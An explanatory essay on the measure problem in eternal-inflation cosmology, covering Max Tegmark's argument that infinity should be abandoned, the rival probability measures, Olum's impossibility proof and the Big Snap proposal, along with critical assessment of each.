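# Max Tegmark's case against infinity and the measure problem in cosmology

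## How does eternal inflation produce infinity divided by infinity?

The measure problem in cosmology is the lack of an agreed rule for computing probabilities in a universe with infinitely many regions and observers. It arises chiefly in eternal inflation. Inflation is the theory that space expanded enormously in its first moments. In the eternal version, this expansion stops in some places but never everywhere, and the number of places where it stops grows without end. Calculating the fraction of observers who see a given result then means dividing one infinite number by another, which gives no definite value. Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, calls this the greatest crisis in modern physics. He proposes to solve it by denying that anything in nature is infinitely large or infinitely divisible.

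### Why inflation does not stop

Physicists introduced inflation around 1980 to explain features of the universe that they had to assume in the older big bang theory. In the usual models, a field called the inflaton fills space, and its energy makes space expand exponentially. When the field settles to a low energy, the expansion slows, the energy turns into hot matter, and ordinary cosmic history begins. Guth, one of the theory's founders, reviewed what inflation explains in a 2006 talk, *Eternal inflation and its implications*. The visible universe contains about $10^{90}$ particles, which 60 or 70 e-foldings of expansion can account for (one e-folding is a stretch by the factor $e \approx 2.7$). The cosmic microwave background, the radiation left over from the hot early universe, has the same intensity in every direction to one part in 100,000, which makes sense if inflation stretched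 a tiny region that had already become uniform.

Inflation ends by a kind of decay. As with a radioactive substance, a fixed fraction of the inflating space decays in each interval of time. But the inflating space also expands, and in any successful model it expands faster than it decays. Guth gives a simple example in which a stretch of inflating space triples in length during some interval, while a third of it stops inflating and becomes a pocket universe, a region where matter and perhaps observers can form. That leaves two inflating stretches, each as long as the original. One interval later there are four, along with two new pocket universes. After $n$ intervals there are $2^n$ inflating stretches and $2^n - 1$ pocket universes. Real decay is random and happens in three dimensions, but the arithmetic works the same way.

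That example applies to models in which the field stays on a high plateau for a long time. In other models the field rolls steadily down a slope, and the argument depends on quantum fluctuations that nudge it up or down as it rolls. In the time space takes to expand by one e-folding, a region's volume grows by a factor of $e^3$, or about 20, so it becomes about 20 independent regions of the original size. If the chance that the field ends up higher than it started in any one of them exceeds 1 in 20, then on average more than one region is at least as far from the end of inflation as the parent was, and inflation never ends completely. For a bell-shaped distribution, this requires the typical quantum jump to be larger than 0.61 times the classical roll. Guth regards the plateau argument as unassailable and the slope argument as less rigorous but essentially correct.

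*Eternal inflation near inflection points* (Tomberg and Dimopoulos, 2025) expresses the same competition between expansion and decay as one inequality. Let $N$ be the number of e-foldings. The inflating volume is the growth factor $e^{3N}$ times the fraction of space still inflating, which at late times falls as $e^{-\lambda N}$, where $\lambda$ depends on the model. Inflation is eternal when this volume does not shrink to zero, which requires $\lambda \leq 3$.

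Eternal inflation continues forever into the future, but it cannot have gone on forever into the past. Guth reports that, under reasonable assumptions, an inflating region must have a past boundary, which some other physics has to describe. The infinity can therefore grow from a finite beginning.

A minority of physicists reject this argument. *Breaking Eternal Inflation* (2025) argues that it confuses quantum uncertainty, which is a spread in the possible results of a measurement, with real random jumps of the field. In standard quantum theory, such jumps don't happen unless something performs a measurement, and without them nothing pushes the field uphill. But the same paper works with theories in which quantum states collapse spontaneously, and those theories do contain real random jumps. Eternal inflation is then possible again and has to be checked in each model.

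### From a finite patch to infinitely many observers

In the tripling example the number of pocket universes is finite at every step and grows without limit only as time goes on. But a finite patch can yield an infinite volume even without quantum jumps. In 2005 Tegmark, in *What does inflation really predict?*, gave a short demonstration. Suppose the inflaton's energy has a peak, and suppose that across some patch of space the field sits exactly on the peak at one point, $x = 0$, and slightly off it everywhere else. Inflation ends everywhere except at that point. It takes longer to end the closer the field starts to the peak, and a region at distance $x$ expands by a factor proportional to $|x|^{1/\eta}$, where $\eta$ is a negative number that describes how sharply the peak curves. The volume in which inflation has ended is then proportional to

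$$\int |x|^{3/\eta}\,dx .$$

This integral diverges near $x = 0$ whenever $\eta > -3$, and the gently curved peaks required for inflation have $\eta$ between $-1$ and 0. The patch therefore produces infinite volume, containing infinitely many protons, planets and people. No choice of clock removes this infinity, because the end of inflation is a physical event with a definite location in spacetime.

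An infinite universe is a problem only when one wants to make predictions. In the 2004 review *Inflation*, Guth observes that in an eternally inflating universe, anything that can happen does happen, infinitely often. Since nearly everything is possible, the theory can be compared with observation only through what is probable. But the fraction of pocket universes with any particular property is infinity divided by infinity, "a meaningless ratio".

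### Why the order of counting matters

A natural response is to count a finite number of cases, take the fraction, and let the number grow. Tegmark writes the general recipe as a formula. Choose a kind of object to count, a reference object in his terminology, and list all the examples as 1, 2, 3 and so on. Let $\mathbf{p}_i$ stand for the values of the cosmological parameters (the density of dark energy, say, or the curvature of space) that one would measure at object number $i$. The predicted distribution is

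$$f(\mathbf{p}) = \lim_{n \to \infty} \frac{\delta(\mathbf{p} - \mathbf{p}_1) + \delta(\mathbf{p} - \mathbf{p}_2) + \dots + \delta(\mathbf{p} - \mathbf{p}_n)}{n}.$$

The symbol $\delta$ stands for a spike at the measured value, so the sum is a histogram of the first $n$ objects, and the limit extends it to all of them. If the universe held only a finite number of objects, the order of the list wouldn't affect the final histogram, but with infinitely many objects it can.

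The whole numbers show why. In the order 1, 2, 3, 4, every second number is even, so the fraction of even numbers tends to one half. If we instead list two odd numbers, then one even number, and repeat, the list starts 1, 3, 2, 5, 7, 4, 9, 11, 6. Every whole number still appears exactly once, because the odd and even numbers never run out, but the fraction of even numbers now tends to one third. Tegmark gives a more extreme example in *The Multiverse Hierarchy* (2007). If the numbers are sorted digit by digit, as a word processor would sort them, the list starts 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and never gets past the powers of ten, so the fraction of even numbers approaches 100 percent. Guth and Vitaly Vanchurin conclude in *Eternal Inflation, Global Time Cutoff Measures, and a Probability Paradox* (2011) that cutting the list off and taking the limit gives a definite fraction for each ordering, but a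 different ordering can give a different fraction.

Standard probability theory doesn't allow every whole number to have the same probability, so equal probabilities can't remove the need for a list. *The Continuum of Discrete Trajectories in Eternal Inflation* (Vanchurin, 2014) gives a short proof. Under the usual axioms, the probabilities of all the whole numbers must add up to 1. But the total is infinite if every number has the same positive probability, and zero if every number has probability zero.

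Countable additivity, the rule that lets one add up an infinite list of probabilities, is the axiom that rules out a fair lottery over the whole numbers. Weakening it to finite additivity, which covers only finite sums, makes such a lottery possible but not unique. One version gives the even numbers a probability of one half and another gives them one third, though both give every individual number a probability of zero. Vanchurin prefers to assign probabilities to infinite histories, the endless paths one could trace through the branching tree of pocket universes. There are more of these than there are whole numbers, as many as there are points on a line, and a line has a uniform measure, namely length. However, some sets of histories then have no defined probability, so some questions about the universe have no answer.

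Pocket universes have no natural order like the 1, 2, 3, 4 of whole numbers. Tegmark considers the seemingly innocent choice of counting everything within a sphere around some point and letting the sphere grow. Each pocket universe is itself infinite, so the sphere never leaves the pocket universe it started in, and all the others get zero weight.

### The three choices in a measure

A measure is a rule that assigns relative weights to regions or observers so that probabilities can be calculated. Tegmark breaks it down into choosing the reference objects, the order in which to count them, and the initial conditions.

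The choice of reference objects affects the answer a good deal. A region where dark energy is too strong for galaxies to form counts in full if one counts points in space, but not at all if one counts galaxies. Tegmark treats this as ordinary conditional probability and asks only that people say which objects they are counting. Initial conditions, meaning what the inflaton was doing early on, affect the answer under some measures but not others. Both issues can arise with finitely many objects, but the order of counting, which Tegmark calls the hard part, matters only when there are infinitely many.

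Initial conditions introduce a different infinity, the set of possible universes, which would be infinite even if each universe contained a finite number of things. *Gauge symmetry and the arrow of time* (2025) reviews a line of work, begun by Gary Gibbons, Stephen Hawking and John Stewart in 1987, on how to weigh the possible histories of a simple, uniform universe against each other. The natural measure on these histories has infinite total volume, so probabilities are again ambiguous. One group of cosmologists calculated that the probability of inflation is very nearly 1, while another group, using a different measure, calculated 1 in $10^{85}$.

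### The coolness problem

The order of counting matters because reasonable orders give substantially different answers. The clearest example starts with the cutoff most people would try first, which is to count every reference object that has formed by a certain time, calculate the fractions, and let the time go to infinity. Time here means proper time, the time shown by a clock that moves with the expansion of space.

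Tegmark works out what this cutoff implies for the temperature of the microwave background. A region that inflates at a rate $H$ grows in volume as $e^{3Ht}$. If two regions inflate forever at different rates, $H_1$ and the slower $H_2$, the ratio of the slower one's volume to the faster one's shrinks as $e^{-3(H_1 - H_2)t}$. Eventually the fastest region, with rate $H_*$, accounts for practically all the volume. The total volume in which inflation has ended by time $t$ then also grows as $e^{3H_* t}$, so in almost all of it inflation ended very recently.

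After inflation ends in a region, the radiation there cools steadily. For a region to be as cool as 3 K (three degrees above absolute zero) at the time of the count, inflation must have ended there a long time $\Delta t$ earlier. The fraction of all protons, planets or people in regions at least that old is $e^{-3H_*\Delta t}$.

The rate $H_*$ is so large that even one second of extra age reduces the probability to about $10^{-10^{38}}$. Our universe is more than $10^{17}$ seconds old, so the chance of finding a cosmic microwave background below 3 K is about $10^{-10^{56}}$. Even for an observer who already knows that it is below 4 K, the chance is only about $10^{-10^{55.6}}$. The measured value is 2.73 K. Tegmark calls this the coolness problem and remarks that few scientific theories have failed with greater statistical significance. In his view, this rules out the ordering but not eternal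 inflation itself, because the infinite volume that inflation produces does not depend on any choice of clock.

Guth had called the same effect the youngness paradox. Under a proper-time cutoff, almost all observers live in extremely young regions. He once speculated that this could explain why nobody has detected extraterrestrial intelligence, since we would almost certainly be the first civilisation in our part of space, but he thought it more plausible that the method of calculation was wrong. In *Inflation* he notes that nobody is forced to accept these probabilities, because they depend on how one truncates the infinite spacetime.

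*Inflationary Models and Connections to Particle Physics* (2000) uses a toy model to show how the ambiguity arises. In the model, $2^n$ pocket universes form at step $n$, and each lasts for a long fixed time, with observers spread evenly through its lifetime. If we stop the clock at some step, just over half of all the pocket universes so far have only just formed, so young ones dominate the sample. If we instead count the whole lifetime of every pocket universe formed up to that step, observers are spread evenly over all ages. Both procedures eventually cover the same infinite set, but they give different distributions of ages.

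The second cutoff that Tegmark examines uses the scale factor, a number $a$ that measures how much space has stretched since a chosen starting moment. One counts everything that formed before space had stretched by a given amount. Fast inflation no longer gets extra weight, because a region that expands quickly also reaches the cutoff quickly. The volume in which inflation has ended grows as $a^{3+\eta}$, a power between the square and the cube, rather than exponentially as before. Temperature is inversely proportional to $a$, so the chance of a background cooler than $T$ is proportional to $T^{3+\eta}$. For an observer who knows that the background is below 4 K, the chance that it is below 3 K is $(3/4)^{3+\eta}$, or about 0.5.

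Both calculations use the same potential, field and spacetime, but they count differently, which changes the probability from $10^{-10^{55.6}}$ to about 1/2. The counting method also changes other predictions. If the inflaton's energy has several peaks, a proper-time cutoff gives nearly all the weight to universes that came down from the highest peak, with a slight preference for flatter peaks. A scale-factor cutoff gives nearly all the weight to universes from the flattest peak, regardless of its height. Since the peak affects what observers see, experiments test the choice of measure along with the rest of the theory.

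### Rival measures and the present state of the problem

The scale-factor cutoff passes one test but could still be wrong. Its clock belongs to a continuous family of possible clocks, and a slight change in one direction brings back the youngness paradox, while a slight change in the other makes most observers random fluctuations in cold, empty space. Tegmark's more basic objection is that no observer can measure the global value of either cutoff's clock, only differences or ratios within their own region. He suggests that a proper physical question should refer only to things someone could observe, which would exclude both cutoffs.

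Causal-patch measures avoid a global clock by counting only what lies within reach of a single observer's path through spacetime. The speed of light limits this region, which is finite in the cases of interest. The answer depends on where one assumes the path begins, so part of the ambiguity moves into the initial conditions. The stationary measure, which Andrei Linde and colleagues proposed, keeps a clock but starts it separately for each kind of process, when that process settles into steady growth. This removes the youngness paradox. Critics reply that the measure favours extreme values that do not match observation, both for the strength of gravity and for the lumpiness of the early universe.

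Pocket-based measures, which Tegmark discusses at most length, order the objects inside each pocket universe first and then merge the lists. The merging raises the even-number puzzle again, since taking objects alternately from pockets A and B gives the two equal weight, while taking two from A for each one from B gives A double. He lists five candidate weightings, including weighting by volume and by the number of objects, and finds problems with these two. If longer inflation gets more weight, the greatest weight goes to histories in which the field was stuck in a dip for an immensely long time before it escaped, and for any such history an even longer one exists. He calls this the pothole paradox and takes it as a reason to give all infinite pockets equal weight. He presents this as a heuristic argument, and in 2005 he described the ordering problem as wide open.

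The measure problem is still unsolved. *The Universe Learning Itself* (2025) reports that different ways of slicing time give different answers and that there is no consensus on a natural measure. *A Small Patch Hypothesis in Cosmology* (2026) lists the measure problem and the youngness paradox among inflation's open problems, and finds them most acute where inflation is eternal. Janssen (2026), in *A gentle introduction to the cosmological multiverse*, also calls the measure problem unsolved.

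Tomberg and Dimopoulos are somewhat more hopeful. They agree that nobody has fully solved the measure problem but think that most approaches lead to similar conclusions. Still, their own results depend heavily on how regions are weighted. They find that typical examples of a popular class of models, designed to produce black holes in the early universe, inflate eternally. If regions are weighted by volume, the typical place for life in these models is far lumpier on large scales than what astronomers see, which would rule the models out. Without that weighting, the models are not ruled out this way, since they do contain regions like ours. But cosmologists rely on the same weighting when they argue that inflation is a likely way for a universe to start, because even very rare inflating regions come to fill most of the volume. Tomberg and Dimopoulos leave open how serious the threat to the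 models is.

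## Why does Tegmark blame infinity, and what does he propose?

For about a decade, Tegmark accepted an infinite universe as the natural interpretation of the evidence and expected physicists to find the right measure for it. He gradually came to suspect that infinity itself was the problem.

### How his view changed

*Parallel Universes* (Tegmark, 2003), a survey of multiverse theories, distinguished four levels. Level I is the rest of our own space, too far away for its light to have reached us. Level II is the other pocket universes, Level III the branches of the quantum wave function, and Level IV all possible mathematical structures. Tegmark wrote that the problem of computing probabilities was growing "from a minor nuisance into a major embarrassment", and that it was mild at Level I, severe at Level II and horrendous at Level IV. Yet he did not object to infinite space, which was part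 of the simplest model that fitted the data. He even listed finite space among the "ad hoc postulates" that people add to a theory to get rid of parallel universes.

One passage in the survey does point towards Tegmark's later view. A region the size of our observable universe can hold only a limited number of arrangements of matter, so in an infinite space the arrangements start to repeat after about $10^{10^{115}}$ metres. He asked why infinite space should count for more than a finite region that wide.

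In his 2005 paper on the predictions of inflation, Tegmark wrote that nature has some correct measure and that physicists need to find it, as they had for statistical mechanics and quantum physics. A few months later, in *How did it all begin?* (2005), he said these successes made him "hopeful that inflation will follow suit". The precedents are only partly comparable, because cosmologists observe a single pocket universe and can't check a proposed rule against thousands of repeated measurements, as experimenters can in quantum physics.

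By 2012 he sounded less hopeful. In *How unitary cosmology generalizes thermodynamics and solves the inflationary entropy problem*, Tegmark (2012) wrote that until someone solves the measure problem, inflation "strictly speaking cannot make any testable predictions at all". It therefore fails the philosopher Karl Popper's requirement that a scientific theory be open to refutation. In the same paper he compared space to a rubber band, which looks continuous until it stretches so far that its atoms matter. He called the corresponding breakdown of space the Big Snap.

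Tegmark's book *Our Mathematical Universe*, published in January 2014, still presents infinite space as the prediction of the leading theory. In the interview *Max Tegmark on the mathematical universe*, Muehlhauser quotes a passage from the book saying that space "isn't merely really really big, but actually infinite" and contains infinitely many exact copies of each reader. But Tegmark also suspects in the book that physicists have trouble with measures because they embraced infinity too eagerly.

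Tegmark developed this suspicion into a full argument in 2014, when the website Edge asked scientists and writers its annual question, which that year was what scientific idea was ready for retirement. His answer, in the essay *Infinity* (Tegmark, 2014), was infinity. The phrase about the greatest crisis in modern physics comes from this essay. John Brockman included it in the collection *This Idea Must Die*, and *Discover* magazine ran it in February 2015 as *Infinity Is a Beautiful Concept*.

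### The argument

Tegmark separates two assumptions that physicists usually make together. One is that things can be infinitely big: space can have infinite volume, time can go on forever, and there can be infinitely many objects. The other is that things can be infinitely small, meaning that space is a continuum. Even a litre of it then contains infinitely many points, and nothing bad happens however far it stretches. His argument connects the two and can be set out in four steps:

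1. Inflation produces infinite volume.
2. In an infinite volume, infinitely many copies of any experimenter obtain each physically possible result, so physicists cannot calculate how probable a result is.
3. Inflation can produce infinite volume only if space is a continuum that stretches without limit.
4. Physics has to be able to predict. So we should drop the continuum, after which inflation makes only a finite volume and both infinities are gone.

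Tegmark also expects that without a continuum, black holes would no longer contain points of infinite density, and that the infinities that appear when physicists try to combine gravity with quantum theory might go away. He offers all this as a bet, calling infinity his "prime suspect" without claiming to have proved that it is to blame.

Even if every step is right, the argument covers only the volume that inflation makes. Space could have been infinite before inflation began. The book allows for this. As Muehlhauser quotes it, infinitely many copies of us require only that an infinite space full of hot matter existed early on, with random variations from place to place. Eternal inflation is only one way to produce such a space. Step 3 also assumes that a grainy space cannot gain new grains as it expands, which is a question for physics that the rubber band analogy cannot settle.

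### What his supporting points show

Tegmark says we have no direct evidence for either kind of infinity, and he gives several reasons to think we could do without both.

Tegmark notes that nobody has measured anything to more than about 17 decimal places, while a distance in a continuum takes infinitely many decimals to specify. This shows that no experiment has needed the continuum. But a continuum measured with imperfect instruments would give the same results, so this is not evidence that space is grainy. Many physicists suspect that space behaves differently at the Planck length, about $10^{-35}$ metres. Grains of that size would affect the length of a one-metre rod only around the 35th decimal place.

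The observable universe contains about $10^{89}$ objects, mostly photons. This count would be finite even in an infinite universe, because light has had only a limited time to reach us. It is therefore not evidence for or against an infinite universe.

The best computer simulations of galaxies, weather and elementary particles use finite resources and treat everything as finite. Tegmark concludes that if we can work out what happens next without infinity, "surely nature can too". Perhaps it can, but the success of a simulation doesn't show whether it does. Programmers usually write these simulations to approximate continuous equations, and check them by making the grid finer and seeing whether the answer converges. Tegmark (2007) drew a weaker conclusion from the same fact in *The Mathematical Universe*, saying that the success of discrete approximations leaves open whether the universe resembles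 the continuous model or the discrete one.

His best point, I'd say the one that does real work, concerns air.

Engineers treat air as a smooth substance with a density, pressure and velocity at every point, and the resulting equation explains sound, flight and weather, even though air consists of atoms. A continuous equation can therefore work extremely well for something that isn't continuous, so the success of such equations for space is weak evidence that space is continuous. But physicists believe in atoms because experiments revealed them, and no experiment has yet revealed grains of space. Tegmark also pointed out in 2007 that something discrete can arise from something continuous, since continuous quantum fields can produce a discrete crystal, which looks continuous again on large scales.

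Together these points remove a reason to believe in the continuum. They give hardly any evidence against it, so the case for dropping it depends mostly on the measure problem.

### The Computable Universe Hypothesis

Tegmark had already proposed eliminating the continuum in 2007, for reasons that had more to do with logic than with cosmology. *The Mathematical Universe* starts from the assumption that a physical reality exists independently of humans. He argues that a complete description of this reality cannot rely on human words such as "particle", so it must consist of abstract entities and the relations between them. He calls this a mathematical structure, and he holds that the physical world is such a structure rather than merely obeying one.

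It therefore matters which structures are well defined. Tegmark worried about results by Kurt Gödel, Alonzo Church and Alan Turing, who showed that some mathematical questions have no general method of solution. He illustrates the difficulty with prime numbers. A program can always find out whether a given number is prime, and then stop. But a program that looks for twin primes (pairs such as 11 and 13, which differ by two) above a given number will search forever if there are none.

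The Computable Universe Hypothesis states that the structure of our world "is defined by computable functions", meaning that for every relation in it, some program can work out the answer in a finite number of steps. The program has to describe the universe but doesn't have to run it moment by moment, as it would if we lived in a simulation. The hypothesis rules out the continuum because a typical real number has infinitely many digits, so no program could finish reading it.

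Tegmark thought this might ease the measure problem in two ways. Without a continuum, space might no longer stretch exponentially forever and produce infinite numbers of observers. And if physicists also need probabilities for whole mathematical structures, they could give more weight to simple ones. Every computable structure has a finite description, so a structure with a description $n$ bits long could receive the weight $2^{-n}$, which is about one in a thousand for ten bits. Unequal weights like these can add up to a finite total over an infinite list, while equal weights cannot. But the length of a description depends on the code used to write it, and Tegmark admits that no code is the obvious choice.

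However, a computable universe need not be finite. Computability restricts the rules, not the number of things they apply to. There are infinitely many integers, yet a program can add or compare any two of them and halt. Similarly, an endless grid of points could have each point labelled by three integers and a simple rule for which points are neighbours. The grid is computable because a program can apply the rule to any pair of points, but it can hold infinitely many observers, so the ordering problem returns. The usual illustration of that problem, the fraction of integers that are even, also concerns a computable structure.

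So the hypothesis excludes the infinitely small but allows the infinitely big. Tegmark also named a stricter version, the Computable Finite Universe Hypothesis, which allows only finite structures. Each universe would then have a finite number of observers. But there would still be infinitely many finite structures, and because Tegmark holds that all permitted structures exist, he might need weights for them as well.

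He acknowledges that virtually every successful theory in the history of physics uses real or complex numbers and so violates the hypothesis. He considers replacing these with algebraic numbers such as $\sqrt{2}$, which are solutions of polynomial equations with whole-number coefficients. Computers can add and compare algebraic numbers exactly, and solve equations with them exactly. But integrating an algebraic function can give something that isn't algebraic, which "wreaks havoc" with the differential equations of classical physics. The alternative is to derive the apparent continuum from something discrete, but he did not have a theory that does this.

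### Is it a crisis?

Cosmologists who agree that the measure problem is unsolved disagree about how serious it is. Guth, Kaiser and Nomura (2013), in *Inflationary Paradigm after Planck 2013*, call it "simply an important problem that remains to be solved". They note that inflation's confirmed predictions, such as the near flatness of space, depend on the last stage of inflation in our own region and hardly at all on what came before. The problem also does not make probability theory fail. The candidate measures all obey its ordinary rules, and an event with a probability of 1/10 should still happen about once in ten trials. They compare the situation to the 1920s, when physicists had not yet finished quantum theory but could be confident that it would not predict cars tunnelling out of garages.

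This is a good answer to the claim that physicists can no longer predict anything in practice, but a weaker one to Tegmark's claim that, "strictly speaking", they cannot. Guth and colleagues expect the right measure to give familiar probabilities because those probabilities have worked. Tegmark objects that nobody can derive them from the theory.

Alexander Vilenkin, one of the physicists who developed eternal inflation, takes a view similar to Guth's. In *The Principle of Mediocrity* (2011), he reports that predictions for the microwave background and dark energy are not very sensitive to the choice of measure, but that the theory remains incomplete until someone specifies one. He likens it to Darwin's theory a century ago, which also needed new ideas. Nautilus' *The Crisis of the Multiverse* (2017), like Tegmark, describes physics as losing its ability to make predictions in an infinite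 multiverse.

In *Implications of Planck2015 for inflationary, ekpyrotic and anamorphic bouncing cosmologies*, Ijjas and Steinhardt (2015) consider the measure problem a defect of inflation itself. Inflation's usual predictions rely on weighting by volume, which in a multiverse also leads to the coolness problem. A new measure would therefore have to match volume weighting where its predictions succeed and differ where they fail. Ijjas and Steinhardt prefer to replace inflation with a bouncing cosmology, in which slow contraction smooths the universe before it expands.

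They and Tegmark thus respond to the same failure by discarding different assumptions. Guth and colleagues had already questioned whether giving up inflation would help. In their view, the measure problem also arises in cyclic models, in which the universe repeatedly contracts and expands, and in any other model where everything possible happens infinitely often. If that is right, Tegmark has the better explanation in blaming infinity, because the problem remains in infinite models without inflation.

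### Olum's proof

Cosmologists may have failed to agree on a measure because no good one exists. In *Is there any coherent measure for eternal inflation?*, Olum (2012) proposes two modest axioms and proves that no measure can satisfy both in a simple infinite universe. The first is that your probabilities should not change as time passes if you learn nothing new and nobody relevant comes into existence or ceases to exist. The second is that indistinguishable observers who are together should agree on the chance of anything they can all observe.

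Olum imagines a machine that creates three people every hour, forever. One of the three has a blue card in their pocket and the other two have red cards, but none has looked. The three share an apartment, and a clock in each person's room reads 12:00 when they are created. They all know how the machine works, but not at which step it made them. Since exactly one of the three has a blue card and nothing distinguishes them, each must put the chance of having it at 1/3.

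The machine then closes the doors and silently rearranges the rooms into pairs. It matches the two red-card holders from step 1 with the blue-card holders from steps 1 and 2, those from step 2 with the blue-card holders from steps 3 and 4, and so on. Everyone gets a partner because there are always more blue-card holders in later steps. Some people must wait many hours for a partner, so the machine slows time in their rooms, and every clock reads 12:30 when the doors open again.

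Each pair now contains exactly one blue card, so by the second axiom each person must put their chance at 1/2. But everyone knew in advance that this would happen and has learned nothing, so by the first axiom the chance must still be 1/3, and no measure can give both answers.

The contradiction depends on infinity. If the machine stopped after ten steps, there would be 10 blue cards and 20 red ones, and ten red-card holders would never find a partner. If the universe ended before they could be paired, anyone who reached 12:30 would have learned that they were not among those ten, so it would be reasonable for them to move from 1/3 to 1/2.

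One can escape by giving up an axiom, as Guth and Vanchurin do when they accept that probabilities may change merely because time passes. Olum objects with a thought experiment. You are outside a house with one locked door and one unlocked door. At noon your measure makes you 99 percent sure that the front door is the unlocked one, and you know that ten seconds later it will make you 99 percent sure that the back door is, although nobody will touch the locks. At one second past noon a tiger appears, and you are ten seconds' run from either door. You can run to the front door, which you will be nearly certain is locked by the time you arrive, or to the back door, which you believe is locked now. Olum considers both choices nonsense.

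Real inflation differs from the machine, and in some cases it allows pocket-based measures, which satisfy the axioms because they never cut an observer's life in two. But Olum finds these measures unacceptable for other reasons. They can favour universes far lumpier or far smoother than ours. They also give most of the weight to Boltzmann brains, short-lived observers who have false memories and form by random fluctuation in the endless cold future of a pocket universe. Collisions between pocket universes are another problem.

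The proof supports the second step of Tegmark's argument better than anything in his essay. It suggests that the difficulty goes deeper than a lack of consensus. Olum also agrees that no finite universe has measure problems, but he does not conclude that ours is finite, because a situation could exist even if we do not know how to reason about it. Guth and colleagues make the same objection more bluntly: "Nature does not care whether we understand it or not."

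This is the weakest point in Tegmark's argument, though he could reply that physicists believe in inflation because its predictions came true. If an infinite version of inflation makes no definite predictions, those successes support only versions in which probabilities make sense. This is a reason to withhold belief from infinite inflation, but it does not show that the universe is finite, and it fails if someone finds an acceptable measure.

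### Tegmark's own use of infinity

Tegmark has also used infinite space to explain probability in quantum mechanics, in *Born in an Infinite Universe* (2010), written with the cosmologist Anthony Aguirre. Quantum theory assigns each possible result of a measurement a number called an amplitude. Under the Born rule, the probability of a result is the square of its amplitude's size. In the many-worlds interpretation every result occurs, so it is hard to see what the probability refers to. If space is infinite and contains infinitely many identical laboratories carrying out the same measurement, the probability can be the fraction of them that get a given result.

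The mathematics behind this is a version of the law of large numbers. Let $p$ be the squared amplitude for one result, and let $N$ laboratories make the measurement. The combined quantum state contains a term for every possible list of results. The terms in which the fraction differs from $p$ by more than $\varepsilon$ have a total squared amplitude of at most

$$\frac{p(1-p)}{N\varepsilon^2}.$$

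This is 0.0025 for $p = 1/2$, a million laboratories and a deviation of one percentage point. It falls to zero as $N$ goes to infinity. One can then discard the deviant terms, and in all the remaining terms the fractions agree with the Born rule.

With a finite number of laboratories, the deviant terms never vanish completely. Ignoring them because their squared amplitude is tiny means treating a small squared amplitude as a small probability, which is the rule the argument was supposed to explain. The approach therefore loses its main attraction in the finite universe Tegmark now favours. Keeping the infinite version as an approximation, as physicists do when they treat air as a continuous fluid, would not save the explanation, because it requires the remainder to be exactly zero.

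Physics Today's review of *Our Mathematical Universe* calls the book's argument circular because Tegmark assumes that mathematical objects such as the real numbers are part of physical reality. The real numbers form the continuum that he wants physics to abandon.

None of this refutes the case against infinity, since a physicist can explore an assumption in one paper and argue against it in another. But in 2005 Tegmark cited quantum physics as a field that had found its measure, and if he is right that nothing is infinite, he needs a different explanation of why that measure works.

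## Would a finite universe solve the measure problem?

Tegmark's remedy works only if space runs out of grains as it stretches. He considered this possibility in an appendix to the 2012 paper that introduced the Big Snap, where he was much less confident than in his later essay.

### Can space gain new grains?

The appendix is about degrees of freedom, the independent quantities needed to specify the state of a physical system. Let $N$ be the number of degrees of freedom in a region that expands along with the universe. Tegmark lists three possibilities and finds a difficulty with each: $N$ is infinite, $N$ changes as the region expands, or $N$ stays the same.

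An infinite $N$ fits badly with the suspicion that space behaves differently at the Planck length. If it does, a region may hold no more than about one degree of freedom per Planck-sized cell. Some versions of the holographic principle set an even lower limit, equal to the region's surface area in Planck units.

That lower limit suggests that $N$ grows. The observable universe has a radius of about $10^{26}$ metres, which allows $10^{120}$ degrees of freedom. The same region once had a radius of perhaps $10^{-28}$ metres during inflation, which allows only $10^{12}$, so the rest must have appeared since. Physicists would then need a theory of when and where new degrees of freedom appear, what state they start in, and how they disappear when space contracts. Tegmark knew of no complete theory of this kind. He also notes that newer versions of the holographic principle, which limit something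 other than the contents of a volume, avoid the conclusion that $N$ grows.

This second possibility leaves a gap in the rubber-band argument. A rubber band cannot gain atoms, but a discrete space that adds grains as it grows can expand forever while the grains stay the same distance apart. Like the endless computable grid, such a universe still has a measure problem. Tegmark therefore needs a constant $N$ as well as a discrete space. A constant $N$ has some support, since both classical and quantum mechanics assume that degrees of freedom are neither created nor destroyed.

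In a footnote, Tegmark mentions a more radical solution, which is to deny that things exist independently once they pass beyond our horizon. *A Small Patch Hypothesis in Cosmology* points out that if dark energy is a true cosmological constant, the region we can observe stays finite however long we wait. On the radical view, that region would be all that exists, so the universe would be finite whether or not space is discrete.

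### The Big Snap

If $N$ is constant, the grains move apart as space expands. In a volume $V$ their typical spacing is

$$a = \left(\frac{V}{N}\right)^{1/3},$$

which grows in proportion to the scale factor. Nobody knows exactly what happens when $a$ becomes large. At $10^{26}$ metres there would be less than one degree of freedom in our whole observable region. Tegmark expects life to end long before that, perhaps when there is less than one per atom ($a$ above $10^{-10}$ metres) or one per proton ($10^{-15}$ metres).

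A grainy space should also affect light. On a simple lattice, a photon of energy $E$ travels at a speed

$$\frac{v}{c} \approx 1 - \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{aE}{\hbar c}\right)^2,$$

where $\hbar$ is the reduced Planck constant. Energetic photons are slightly slower, and over billions of years they fall behind. If two photons leave a distant source together and their energies differ by $\Delta E$, an amount similar to the energies themselves, they arrive separated by roughly

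$$\Delta t \sim \frac{1}{H}\left(\frac{a\,\Delta E}{\hbar c}\right)^2,$$

where $1/H$ is about $10^{17}$ seconds. Gamma-ray bursts, brief flashes from very distant explosions, are good for this test. In one burst, GRB 910711, photons differing by 200 keV arrived within about 0.01 seconds of each other, which puts $a$ below about $10^{-21}$ metres.

Tegmark then asks how surprising such a small spacing is. In eternal inflation, different regions stretch by different amounts before inflation ends. A region that has stretched more has more volume and more observers, until the spacing reaches some fatal value $A$. He therefore gives the spacing that observers find the probability density

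$$f(a) = \frac{4a^3}{A^4} \quad \text{for } a < A.$$

The chance of a spacing below some limit $a_{\max}$ is then $(a_{\max}/A)^4$. Tegmark takes $A = 10^{-19}$ metres, which assumes life needs grains 10,000 times smaller than a proton. The chance of a spacing as small as ours is $(10^{-21}/10^{-19})^4 = 10^{-8}$. The median observer would find $a$ at 84 percent of the fatal value, have only a couple of billion years left, and already see the delays in gamma-ray bursts.

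The fourth power comes from treating all values of $a$ as equally likely before volume is taken into account. If all numbers of e-foldings are equally likely, the power is three and the chance is $10^{-6}$, which barely reduces the conflict with the burst data. The weighting by volume matters more, because it is itself a choice of measure. Tegmark states his result only for the case where the number of observers is proportional to volume. That is a natural assumption in a finite universe, where one can count all the observers. But a measure that gives no extra weight to volume would remove the conflict, so the test depends partly on the choice of measure, which finiteness was meant to settle.

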